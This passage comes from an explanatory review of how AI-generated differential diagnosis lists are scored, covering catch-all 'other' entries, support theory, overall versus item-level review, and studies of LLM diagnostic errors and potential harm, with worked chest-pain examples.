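That argument is a good reason to make the condition prominent, but a poor reason to change its probability. The action threshold is already low because finding a clot has a large benefit, so a physician who applies it to a probability that the model has raised for safety counts the danger twice. The physician also can't undo the adjustment without knowing its size. This is a problem when a scan is riskier than usual, for example in pregnancy. Because the percentages must total 100, the extra 20 points for pulmonary embolism are taken from other conditions, including pneumonia, which also needs prompt treatment.

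Heston and Hwang write that excessive caution leads to unnecessary imaging, lost hospital capacity and the diagnosis of small clots that may not need treatment. A list can avoid these problems by giving pulmonary embolism a probability of 5% and a separate label such as "exclude today". Some of the systems and scoring methods already discussed similarly separate a condition's probability from the need to exclude it, including Green Shielding with its safety-critical set.

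Separating probabilities from recommendations in the output only helps if the model's recommendations do not influence its probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four diagnostic tasks with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. They asked the model for the probability of a condition, then gave it the same case in a new conversation and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability included everything the model had inferred about the patient, also knowing its decision would not help predict whether the patient had the condition.

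In every combination of model and task, the model's decision carried some information beyond its percentage. Using the decision reduced prediction error by an average of about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4. A model's percentage therefore doesn't fully explain why it recommends a scan, though the gap was small for the stronger models.

Yamin and colleagues also changed the prompt to say that the accuracy of the probability would be scored. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did between repeated runs of the original prompt, while Llama 4's changed considerably more. If GPT-5 had been raising its probabilities as a precaution, the new instruction should have changed its answers more. This is weak evidence against deliberate exaggeration, and none of the tasks involved a suspected pulmonary embolism.

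### An unconfirmed diagnosis in the patient's record

A condition given too much probability can carry over from the differential diagnosis into the patient's notes. If an AI system writes "pulmonary embolism not excluded" there, the next physician or model to read the notes may treat the phrase as a sign that someone had a reason to suspect a clot. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) uses the term "diagnostic overcall" for an unsupported possible diagnosis that an AI system records and a clinician would have left out.

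Researchers tested whether overcalls spread from notes into summaries, using the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection that predates AI-written notes. For each admission, a language model rephrased a passage from the notes without changing its meaning. It then made a second version that added a diagnosis found nowhere else in the record, worded as a possibility. Other models read the full record with one of the two versions and summarized the hospital stay. The researchers counted an overcall as having spread if the added diagnosis appeared in the summary of the record that contained it but not in the other summary.

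The main model, Gemma-4-26B, repeated overcalls in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The two models whose summaries were rated most accurate repeated overcalls most often, perhaps because they included more of what was in the notes. When a different model wrote the overcalls, the main model repeated only 10.2% of the related ones and 8.3% of the unrelated ones, probably because the added phrases were shorter.

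The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. The prompt included an instruction to preserve the uncertainty in the notes, so the models were largely following instructions. This makes the problem harder to catch, because a summary can accurately reflect a record that is wrong. The usual measures of summary quality hardly changed, with only two of 70 comparisons showing a statistically detectable difference, both small.

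A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed in 22 of them with the automated scoring on whether the added diagnosis had spread. But the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be real overcalls, and most of the others reasonable for the patient. Seven of the 14 overcalls had spread, and in this one clinician's judgment, five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often overcalls spread, because the researchers chose equal numbers of pairs with and without spread.

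Liu and colleagues measured whether a diagnosis appeared in the summary and did not ask any model for a probability, so the effect on the probabilities in a later differential is an inference. Suppose the first model's 25% probability for pulmonary embolism leads to "possible pulmonary embolism" being written in a note, and a second model treats the note as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. The probability rises to 40%, although nobody has examined the patient again. A reviewer who finds such a phrase should trace it to the first note that mentions it and check what finding prompted it. If the only source is an earlier model's list, the phrase adds no evidence and should be removed from the case text, as should other clinicians' opinions.

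## The "other" entry and similar catch-all categories

In the chest-pain case, the model gives 15% to "other" and the reviewer gives it 10%. This catch-all category covers every diagnosis the list does not name, including acid reflux, panic attacks, shingles, a collapsed lung, a tear in the aorta, and causes that neither the model nor the reviewer has identified. A distribution needs a catch-all unless its named entries cover every possibility. Without one, the probability of the unnamed diagnoses has to go to the named ones.

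Deleting the "other" entry and rescaling the rest raises the model's probability for pulmonary embolism from 25% to 29.4%, but the reviewer's only from 5% to 5.6%. The gap grows from 20 points to nearly 24, so a study that drops "other" before comparing the two lists exaggerates the difference between their estimates for pulmonary embolism.

A list without a catch-all also can't reflect evidence that none of its entries fits. Suppose the patient develops a band of blisters on one side of the chest, which suggests shingles. If such a rash has a probability of 0.001 under each named condition, Bayes' rule multiplies every entry by 0.001, and rescaling then restores the original figures, so pulmonary embolism stays at 29.4%. Now suppose the list has an "other" entry at 15%. That entry covers shingles, among other conditions, so the rash has a probability of 0.08 under it, and "other" rises to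 93%.

Pathfinder had no "other" entry. Its designers assumed that its list of lymph node diseases was complete and that a patient had only one of them, which Heckerman and Nathwani considered reasonable for this field. A specialist may be able to list every disease that could explain how a lymph node looks under the microscope, but a short list of causes of chest pain will nearly always be incomplete, because the pain can come from the heart, lungs, esophagus, ribs, skin or anxiety.

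### Faults in the entry

The right probability for "other" depends on which diagnoses are on the list and which patients it is for. A reviewer with access to records can estimate it by counting how often similar patients had a diagnosis that was not on the list. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, each of 70 cases came with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses that AI systems had already proposed. None of the candidates was correct in 18 of the cases, so an "other" entry averaging about 26% would have suited those lists. Most of the cases were published reports of rare diseases or conditions that resemble them, so the figure would probably be lower for everyday patients.

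If "other" is too small, the probabilities of the named conditions add up to too much. Giving it 1% in the chest-pain case means that the five named conditions should account for 99 in 100 such patients. If "other" is too large, the list is less useful. A model that gave it 60% would seldom be badly wrong about any named disease, but its list would give the physician little help in choosing a test.

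A catch-all entry can also overlap a named one, as "chest infection" and pneumonia did in the earlier example. If a list has both chest-wall pain and "non-specific chest pain", some physicians would use the second label for a patient whose pain probably comes from a muscle.

A catch-all can also mix harmless and dangerous conditions. The model's 15% for "other" might be almost all reflux, or it might include 3% for a collapsed lung, which calls for a chest X-ray. Physicians can't check the 15% against a single action threshold, because each condition in the entry has its own.

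"Other" and "unknown" mean different things, although a list may use one label for both. *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis* (2026) has a separate category for each in its tests of models that sort orthopaedic cases in English, Hindi and Punjabi. "Other" covers a broad mixture of conditions, while "Unknown" is for cases with too little evidence to classify, which the system should leave for someone to review. In a diagnosis distribution, missing information is a reason to spread the probability more evenly among the named conditions as well, but it does not by itself make an unnamed disease more likely.

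Two "other" entries with the same probability may not cover the same diagnoses. If the model lists pericarditis and a reviewer does not, pericarditis falls under "other" only for the reviewer. If both entries are 15%, they add nothing to the total variation distance, even if the reviewer and the model disagree about every diagnosis the entries cover.

### Why new evidence is hard to apply

To update a list by Bayes' rule, a physician needs the probability of the new finding under each entry. This probability may be available from published studies for pulmonary embolism, but for "other" it depends on which conditions the entry contains and how likely each one is.

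Suppose a finding has a probability of 0.8 under pulmonary embolism and 0.4 under each of the four remaining named conditions. The table shows the model's updated list under two assumptions about "other".

| Entry | Before the finding | After, if its probability under "other" is 0.1 | After, if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 25% | 44% | 36% |
| The four remaining named conditions | 60% | 53% | 43% |
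| Other | 15% | 3% | 21% |

In the first case, the products are 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015. They total 0.455, so the probability of "other" is 0.015 / 0.455, or about 3%. In the second case, the last product is 0.12 and the total is 0.56, so the probability of "other" is about 21%. The assumption about "other" also changes the probability of pulmonary embolism by 8 points.

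The probability of a finding under "other" is a weighted average over the conditions inside it:

P(finding | other) = Σ w(j) × P(finding | j)

Here w(j) is condition j's share of the entry, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose reflux makes up 80% of "other" and a collapsed lung makes up 20%. If a finding has a probability of 0.05 under reflux and 0.9 under a collapsed lung, its average probability under "other" is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.22.

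The 0.22 average is valid only for the first finding. Once that finding is observed, the collapsed lung makes up 0.18 / 0.22, or 82%, of the "other" entry. If a second finding has the same two probabilities, 0.05 and 0.9, its average under "other" is about 0.75. A physician or program that used 0.22 again would considerably underestimate the probability of "other". Even if the two findings are independent given each disease in the entry, they are not independent given the entry as a whole. Pathfinder's first version had a similar problem when it combined disease subtypes that had different features.

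A reviewer can deal with this by calculating the update twice, once with the lowest plausible probability under "other" and once with the highest. The reviewer needs to know what the entry contains only if the action threshold lies within the resulting range for pulmonary embolism, which is 36% to 44% here.

### How naming a diagnosis changes its probability

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, measured how physicians' tendency to underrate unnamed diagnoses affects a catch-all entry. They gave 59 house officers (hospital doctors in training) at Stanford University a short case about a 22-year-old woman who had had pain in her lower right abdomen for 12 hours and whose last normal period had been four weeks earlier. Half the doctors, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and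 "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses: appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told both groups that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%.

The short list's "none of the above" covers the same possibilities as the long list's three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" combined, so the probabilities should match. On average, the short-list group gave it 50%, while the long-list group gave the same possibilities a total of 69% (p < 0.005). The extra probability came mostly from gastroenteritis, which averaged 31% in the short list and 16% in the long one. By subtraction, ectopic pregnancy went from about 19% to 15%. Gastroenteritis would therefore have seemed clearly more likely than ectopic pregnancy to a doctor who saw the short list, but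 about equally likely to one who saw the long list.

The result fits Tversky and Koehler's 1994 support theory, which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. They generally give a higher probability to a description that lists specific possibilities than to one that leaves them out. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" will seem more probable than "death from an accident", though both cover the same deaths. The longer description can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or draw their attention to ones they already had in mind. Any doctor would think of appendicitis for pain in the lower right abdomen, so forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the Stanford result.

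In a second, more direct test of attention, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average was 14% for death during the admission, 26% for death later in the first year, 55% for survival of between one and ten years, and 69% for longer survival. The four outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, so the averages should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. The physicians could not have forgotten that a patient might live for five years.

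Another possible explanation is that people overestimate whatever they are asked about. To test this, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the probability that the man would survive the admission, and the other half the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. With only two possibilities, the excess disappeared, as support theory predicts.

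Naming diagnoses also affected decisions. In another experiment, 148 students read about a woman with lupus, an autoimmune disease, who was taking steroids and had a fever and headache. The case ended with a note that many diagnoses were possible. One version gave only sinusitis as an example, and the other added four more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. Twenty percent of students who read the first version chose a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% of those who read the second, although the facts about the patient were the same.

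None of these experiments shows how large "none of the above" should have been, because the cases had no outcomes to compare with. The Stanford doctors may have underestimated it in the short list, overestimated its parts in the long one, or both. The physicians in Tel Aviv did overestimate, because every group's average was above the frequency in the medical literature.

A reviewer who calls a model's "other" entry too large may therefore be underestimating diagnoses because nobody has named them. In the chest-pain case, the reviewer's 10% could be the less accurate figure. The Stanford doctors gave the remaining possibilities 50% when they were unnamed and 69% when some were named, a ratio of about 0.72. If the reviewer underestimated "other" by the same ratio, naming its contents would raise the 10% to about 14%, close to the model's 15%. The ratio may be different here, but an effect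 of this size could account for the disagreement.

### Non-specific abdominal pain

For decades, surgeons have used "non-specific abdominal pain" as a catch-all diagnosis for sudden abdominal pain when the usual examination and tests show no cause. In the early 1970s, a computer program in Leeds, England, used Bayes' rule to divide probability among this diagnosis and six named conditions, including appendicitis.

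This entry could be updated, because the program's developers could count how often each finding occurred in earlier patients with the same label. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) compared a version based on the records of 600 patients with one based on the estimates of six clinicians. An "other" entry that a model has just written has no measured probability for each finding, because it has not been applied to many real patients.

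The "non-specific pain" label still did not make the list complete. Of 304 patients at the Leeds hospital in 1971, 149 turned out to have non-specific pain, but eight had a condition that fitted none of the seven entries, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a perforated bowel cancer. The program could not have diagnosed these eight correctly. The non-specific group also included a few patients with a known cause that did not need surgery, such as a urinary infection, so the label partly meant "no operation needed".

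Probabilities calculated from one group of patients may also be inaccurate for another. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program for acute abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and clinicians in 65%. These figures cover all diagnoses, so they don't show how much of the error came from a catch-all category. But the probability for a catch-all is likely to transfer badly, because the mix of conditions in it can differ between hospitals.

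*Pathology is common in subsequent visits after admission for non-specific abdominal pain* (Ravn-Christensen, Qvist and colleagues, 2019) reports how often patients given that label later received a specific diagnosis. Over three months in 2014, a Danish hospital admitted 1,474 patients with acute abdominal pain and discharged 390 of them (26%) with a diagnosis of non-specific abdominal pain. The researchers excluded another 155 who received the label but had a planned follow-up appointment; including them would raise the share to 37%. Within three months, 64 of the 390 had returned with abdominal pain, and 25 of those (6% of the 390) then received a specific diagnosis.

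Many of the 25 had gallstones or another bile duct or gallbladder problem, including one who had gallbladder inflammation with sepsis. Four had appendicitis, and in two of them the appendix had perforated. One was constipated and one was pregnant. None of the 390 died or turned out to have cancer during the follow-up, so for most of them the label did no harm. The 6% could be too low, because some patients who never returned may have had an undetected disease. It could also be too high, because the cause found at a later visit may not have caused the first pain, although half of those with a specific diagnosis returned within four days.

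The Danish figures also show why a mixed entry is hard to update. At the first admission, 11 of the 25 patients with a missed diagnosis (44%) had a raised white blood cell count, compared with 79 of the 358 other patients whose count was recorded (22%). A single figure for the whole label would hide that difference. A raised count roughly doubles the odds that a patient in this group has a specific disease. Ravn-Christensen and colleagues suggest selecting high-risk patients for scans instead of scanning everyone.

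### How current studies treat the entry

Some systems have no entry for unlisted diagnoses. *MedClarify* (2026), a system that generates follow-up questions for a patient, prompts a model for five specific diseases, each with a confidence score. The prompt lists peripheral neuropathy (nerve damage in the limbs) as too general and Guillain-Barré syndrome, one of its causes, as acceptable. This avoids vague labels, but a "possible" disease scores between 0.6 and 0.9, so the scores for five possible diseases would add up to at least 300%. The scores can rank diseases, but they are not a probability distribution and do not show how likely it is that all five are wrong.

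Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, used a fixed list with a catch-all to study how a model's diagnoses change as it receives more information. For each of 181 cases, the list contained 8 to 12 candidate diagnoses and OTHER. The model, DeepSeek V3.2, had to divide a total probability of 1 among these entries and could not add, rename or merge any. Because the named entries stay the same throughout a case, OTHER always covers the same diagnoses, so its probability can be compared from one stage to the next. If the model wrote a new list at each stage, the probability of "other" could rise or fall simply because a diagnosis had moved in or out of it.

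However, the correct diagnosis was always among the named candidates, so the ideal probability for OTHER was 0% in every case. Ling also ran a separate experiment on 50 cases, in which the list came from diagnoses suggested by the initial description, and added the correct diagnosis if it was missing. Leaving those incomplete lists unchanged would have tested whether the model assigned probability to OTHER when it should.

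The model's probabilities were also unstable. When it received the same evidence again, its top diagnosis changed in 37.5% to 52.9% of comparisons. Ling therefore treats the probability results as secondary. A reviewer would need to run the model several times on the same evidence before interpreting a small change in the probability of OTHER.

The rheumatology study included 18 cases with no correct diagnosis on the list. In these cases, six of the nine model set-ups gave a wrong answer a probability of 90% or more at least once. The researchers then added "None of the above" to every list. GPT-6 Sol, the most accurate model on the cases that included the correct diagnosis, never chose it. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 cases and Microsoft-Decision-1 in 3. Laya chose it in 9, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where a named answer was correct, so it was no better at recognising an incomplete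 list.

These results concern the answer each model selected. A model could have given "None of the above" a reasonable 30% in every case and still selected a named diagnosis at 40%. To judge the probabilities given to "None of the above," a study would need to compare their average in the 18 cases with their average in the 52. A reviewer can't assume that a model uses the option sensibly just because the list includes it.

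### Unpacking the entry

Redelmeier and colleagues advise clinicians to unpack broad categories, meaning to replace them with the specific possibilities they contain, and to compare diagnoses at a similar level of detail. For a review, this means naming the main conditions inside "other", giving each a probability and adding them up again. The chest-pain reviewer, who first gave "other" 10%, might write:

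| Condition inside "other" | Reviewer's probability |
|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 5% |
| Panic attack | 3% |
| Collapsed lung | 2% |
| Shingles, before the rash appears | 1% |
| Aortic dissection | 0.2% |
| Anything else | 2.8% |
| **Total** | **14%** |

The reviewer's list now adds up to 104%. Dividing every entry by 1.04 makes "other" about 13.5% and lowers pulmonary embolism from 5% to 4.8%. The reviewer now has little reason to object to the model's 15% for "other", but the disagreement about pulmonary embolism is about as large as before.

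Naming the conditions may have inflated the new total, so it is not necessarily better than the old one. The reviewer should keep both figures, treat 10% to 14% as a range, and check the most probable or most dangerous of the named conditions against published frequencies. Rescaling every entry may also be the wrong correction. If the reviewer thinks chest-wall pain was given too high a probability because its alternatives weren't named, the extra 4 points should come from that entry.

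Two lists can give "other" the same total but divide it very differently among diagnoses. The reviewer's table includes 2.2% for a collapsed lung and aortic dissection, both of which need urgent treatment. If the model's 15% included 10% for aortic dissection, its "other" entry would be implausible even though the total was acceptable. Someone running the review can save the original list and then ask the model to divide its 15%, because asking for the breakdown at the start could change the other probabilities, as it did for the doctors at Stanford.

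Unpacking "other" into named causes can't eliminate it, because nobody can name a cause they haven't thought of. The reviewer can stop when no other cause they can think of would change what the physician does next. A collapsed lung at 2% is worth listing separately if it would lead to a chest X-ray, while reflux and panic attacks could share a line if neither would change today's plan.

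## Lists that look sensible overall but contain specific errors

A list can have a reasonable "other" entry, percentages that add up to 100 and the right diagnosis at the top, and still be badly wrong about one condition. Whether physicians find that error depends largely on whether they give the whole list one score (an overall rating) or judge each diagnosis and its probability separately (an item-level review).

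### Equal distances, unequal errors

Suppose two more models answer the chest-pain case, and both give chest-wall pain 5 points more than the reviewer did. Model A gives 5 points less to pneumonia or pleurisy, while Model B gives 5 points less to pulmonary embolism.

| Entry | Reviewer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-wall pain | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 5% | 5% | 0% |
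| Pneumonia or pleurisy | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Pericarditis | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both lists are at a total variation distance of 0.05 from the reviewer's, which is close agreement, but Model B gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 0%. If the patient then develops a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 for pulmonary embolism, Model A's probability rises from 5% to about 34%. Model B's stays at 0%, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero.

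A physician who gives one mark for the whole list could easily give both models 4 out of 5. Averaging a separate mark for each entry wouldn't help much. If Model B gets 5 out of 5 for five entries and 1 for pulmonary embolism, its average is 4.3.

Small error rates also add up over a list. If each of six entries had a 5% chance of a serious error, independently of the others, about 26% of lists would contain at least one. The exact figure would differ because the probabilities in a list add up to 100%, so the entries are not independent. Still, a model can get 95% of its entries right and produce many lists with a serious error.

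### Right final diagnoses and failed differentials

Scoring can also be too strict, treating any single error as complete failure. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous topics. The study did not score probabilities. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reported that the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

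Medical students matched each model's free-text answer to a set of options, several of which could be correct. An answer counted as "failed" unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. A list with four of the five correct diagnoses therefore failed, as did a list with all five plus an incorrect one.

This rule alone can produce a large gap in failure rates. Suppose a differential question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If the judgments are independent, it gets all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fails about 80% of the time. On a final-diagnosis question with one correct answer, a model that picks that answer 85% of the time fails only 15% of the time.

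The study's regression analysis gives a much smaller gap than the press comparison. Its accuracy measure must have given partial credit, because the differences are too small for all-or-nothing scoring. Accuracy was 13 percentage points higher for final diagnoses than for questions about tests, and 8 points lower for differentials, a gap of 21 points. If the models scored between 90% and 100% on final diagnoses, they scored roughly 69% to 79% on differentials. The press comparison may therefore combine two measures, with partial credit for final diagnoses and none for differentials. HealthDay (2026) gives failure rates for both, above 80% for differentials and below 40% for final diagnoses.

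The models were weakest on differentials under both measures, so the scoring rule probably explains much of the gap's size but not all of it. A list with too many diagnoses fails in the same way as one with too few, so the failure rate can't establish Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models settle on a single answer too early. The failure rate also doesn't show that the models did worse than physicians, because no physicians answered the questions.

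Other features of the study could have affected the scores. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered scores. The cases are public, so some models may have seen them in training, which would have raised their scores. One student scored each answer, which introduces some subjectivity, according to Susana Manso García, a Spanish general practitioner quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*.

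Rao and colleagues also designed an overall score, PrIME-LLM, to penalise models that do well in some areas and badly in others. They plot a model's accuracy in the five areas on a radar chart, join the points, and divide the area of the shape by the area a perfect model would have. With equally spaced axes, this equals the average product of neighbouring accuracies:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

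The PrIME-LLM score barely penalizes a model for one very weak area. A model with 86% accuracy in every area scores 0.74, while a model with 95% in four areas and 50% in the fifth has the same average accuracy and scores 0.73. The models' PrIME-LLM scores spread more widely (0.64 to 0.78) than their overall accuracies (0.81 to 0.90), but squaring the accuracies would produce a similar spread. Readers who want to know whether a model is weak on differentials have to check its score for differentials.

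### Sensible diagnoses supported by the wrong findings

An entry can also look reasonable when the model has reached it partly through an irrelevant finding. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, looked for these errors in five small models that anyone can download. For each of 500 simulated DDXPlus patients, they selected eight findings and showed the models every combination of them. Each time, the model chose from a lettered list of diagnoses. The researchers calculated its margin for the correct diagnosis by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave that diagnosis's letter and subtracting the logarithm of the probability it gave the most probable alternative.

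They then calculated how much a combination of findings changed the margin beyond the effects of its parts. For two findings, a and b:

effect = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

Here v is the margin when the model is given only the findings in brackets. Suppose the margin for pneumonia is −1 with neither fever nor cough, 0 with either one alone, and 3 with both. The effect is 3 − 0 − 0 − 1, or 2, so the two findings together raise the margin by 2 more than the sum of their separate increases.

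A large effect can be medically valid. Fever and cough may well suggest pneumonia more strongly together, and evidence for pneumonia can reasonably lower the margin for asthma. A program therefore sorted the effects into provisional categories, and five senior medical reviewers with PhDs judged 130 of the strong ones. They saw the case, the findings and the direction and size of each effect, but not the model or the program's category. Working independently, all five gave the same judgment on 77% of the effects. After settling their disagreements, they judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid.

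| Program's category | Reviewed | Valid | Questionable | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that support the diagnosis | 30 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Conflicting or cancelling evidence | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Background or medical history | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Negated or absent findings | 20 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Controls or unclear | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 |

All 11 invalid effects were in the category for findings the patient did not have. In some, "no recent travel" increased a model's support for allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome. In others, answers about a rash or peeling skin increased support for influenza or an inguinal hernia (a bulge in the groin).

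Eleven out of 130 is 8.5%, but this is not the models' error rate, because Liao and colleagues deliberately included more effects from the categories likely to contain errors. Negated findings made up 15% of the sample but only 2.5% of all strong effects in the DDXPlus cases. If 11 in 20 effects in that category were invalid and all others were valid, about 1.4% of strong effects would be invalid. This adjusted figure is also unreliable, because the reviewers saw high-strength effects rather than a random selection within each category. Both figures are shares of effects, not cases. Eight findings give 92 combinations of one, two or three, so a low rate per effect could still mean errors in many cases.

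A ranked list would not show some of these influences. When the researchers removed a family history of myasthenia gravis from one case, a model's margin for that disease fell by 9.5, but the disease stayed in first place. In natural logarithms, that is a drop by a factor of about 13,000 in its probability relative to the nearest competitor. A family history is relevant to the diagnosis, but it should not change the probability that much. Liao and colleagues warn that the margins are not calibrated probabilities, so a percentage written by the same model might change much less.

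An invalid effect doesn't always cause a wrong diagnosis. In a hernia case, removing the answers about skin raised the model's margin for hernia and left hernia's rank unchanged, so the model had not depended on those answers.

A reviewer who suspects such an error can delete the finding from the case text and rerun the model several times, because its answers vary. If the chest-pain notes include "no recent travel", deleting the phrase should leave the probability of pulmonary embolism unchanged or raise it slightly, since long journeys are a risk factor. If the probability reliably falls, the model had treated the absence of a risk factor as evidence for a clot. Testing findings one at a time will miss some errors. In the audit, testing single findings revealed none of the 11 invalid effects and testing pairs revealed 4, though this comparison favours larger combinations because the 11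 came from a search that included groups of three.

### Acceptable diagnoses after unsafe decisions

An error can matter to a patient even if the model later reaches the right diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 300 cases presented in stages, although not every system saw every case. The cases came from a cardiology department in China, from MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records, and from ASCENT, a public set of teaching cases. At each stage, the system had to decide on diagnosis, tests, treatment and discharge using only the information available by then.

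The researchers divided each decision into parts and rated them for clinical validity, from 0 (unacceptable) through 1 (suboptimal but defensible) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Each decision received the validity score of its worst part and the harm score of its most dangerous part or omission, so a good diagnosis could not make up for a missing treatment. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated every decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements.

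Many runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The share was 55.2% for the Chinese hospital, 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital runs, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. At the hospital, the most common failure was omitting an urgent action, such as a treatment.

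These percentages partly reflect how many chances each system had to make an error. Cases averaged 2.7 stages in ASCENT, 4.8 at the Chinese hospital and 5.8 in MIMIC-IV, and the harm rates rose in the same order. If each of four decisions had a one-in-five chance of being harmful, 59% of runs would include at least one harmful decision. The sources also differed in their patients and in the systems tested, so the number of stages can't fully explain the differences in harm rates. For the same reason, a study that reports how many diagnosis lists contain at least one serious error should also give the number of entries in the lists.

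The ratings measure potential harm, not what happened to patients. Annotators judged each decision on the evidence available at that stage, but they knew the patient's final diagnosis, which could have made an early omission seem more obvious than it was. The study did not score probabilities, and its results depend on treatment decisions as well as diagnoses.

### Answers rated both valid and harmful

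Physicians can also rate the same answer as both valid and harmful. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), 34 people at a US university asked four older models real or imagined health questions. Nine board-certified physicians divided up the 212 responses, with one physician scoring each for validity, quality of information, reasoning and harm from 0 (very low) to 5 (very high).

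The researchers counted a response as valid if it scored at least 3 for validity, and as harmful if it scored above 2 for harm. By these standards, 76.2% of responses were valid, but 32.7% were harmful. Even if all the invalid responses (23.8%) were also harmful, about 9% of all responses must have been both valid and harmful. For GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives at least 20% of its 40 responses.

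For example, an answer about chest pain could be accurate about muscle strain but leave out the symptoms that require urgent care. A single accuracy score would not reflect that omission. The competition's total score added validity, quality and reasoning but left out harm.

The harm figures don't show how risky everyday use is. The competition offered $1,000 for the submissions with the highest harm ratings, so some participants probably tried to produce harmful answers. The cut-off for harm was 3, which means "average" on the scale, so a physician who chose it may not have meant the answer was dangerous.

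### Errors that item-level review can miss

Item-level review would find the clot missing from Model B's list, but it can miss small errors that add up across entries. Suppose a reviewer accepts any probability within 5 points of their own, and a model answers the chest-pain case with chest-wall pain at 46%, pneumonia or pleurisy at 21%, "other" at 6%, and pulmonary embolism, acute coronary syndrome and pericarditis at 9% each. Every entry passes because each is 4 points from the reviewer's. But the last three conditions now total 27%, compared with the reviewer's 15%. A physician looking at the whole list is more likely to notice that it gives heart and lung emergencies too much probability.

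A fixed margin is also too wide for rare conditions. With a 5-point margin, Model B's 0% for pulmonary embolism would pass, because the reviewer's figure is 5%. The margin therefore needs to differ between entries, and 0% needs a separate check wherever the reviewer considers the condition possible.

An overall rating is usually quicker than judging each entry, as Nathwani's ratings of Pathfinder suggest. By contrast, annotators in Chen and colleagues' study made 4,116 ratings to cover 1,372 decisions. Judging each entry in a diagnosis list may add less work than the number of entries suggests, because the reviewer has to read the case either way. If reading takes three minutes and each judgment takes 20 seconds, 100 cases take about five and a half hours with one judgment per list and just over eight hours with six.

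Reviewers can also save time by checking only some lists in detail, but how they choose those lists affects the error rate they find. Suppose a screening program flags 100 of 1,000 lists, and physicians review 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. They find serious errors in 20 of the flagged lists and 2 of the unflagged ones, or 22% of the lists they reviewed. Applying each group's rate to the whole group gives an estimated 40 faulty lists among the 100 flagged and 36 among the 900 unflagged, or 7.6% overall. Chen and colleagues used this kind of weighting, with a language model for the first screening. The model rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' reference ratings, so it was useful for choosing what to review but could not replace the physicians.

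Item-level review also shows developers which errors to correct. In a separate experiment on 150 errors, Chen and colleagues told the systems either that their decision was not accepted, or what was wrong and what to do instead. Rejection alone resolved 24.8% of the errors, while specific correction resolved 73.6%. But within two stages, a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared after 30.2% of the specific corrections, compared with 19.7% of the rejections. If a developer corrects one entry in a diagnosis list, a physician therefore needs to recheck the other entries, especially since their percentages have to change to keep the total at 100.

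### Allowing for defensible differences

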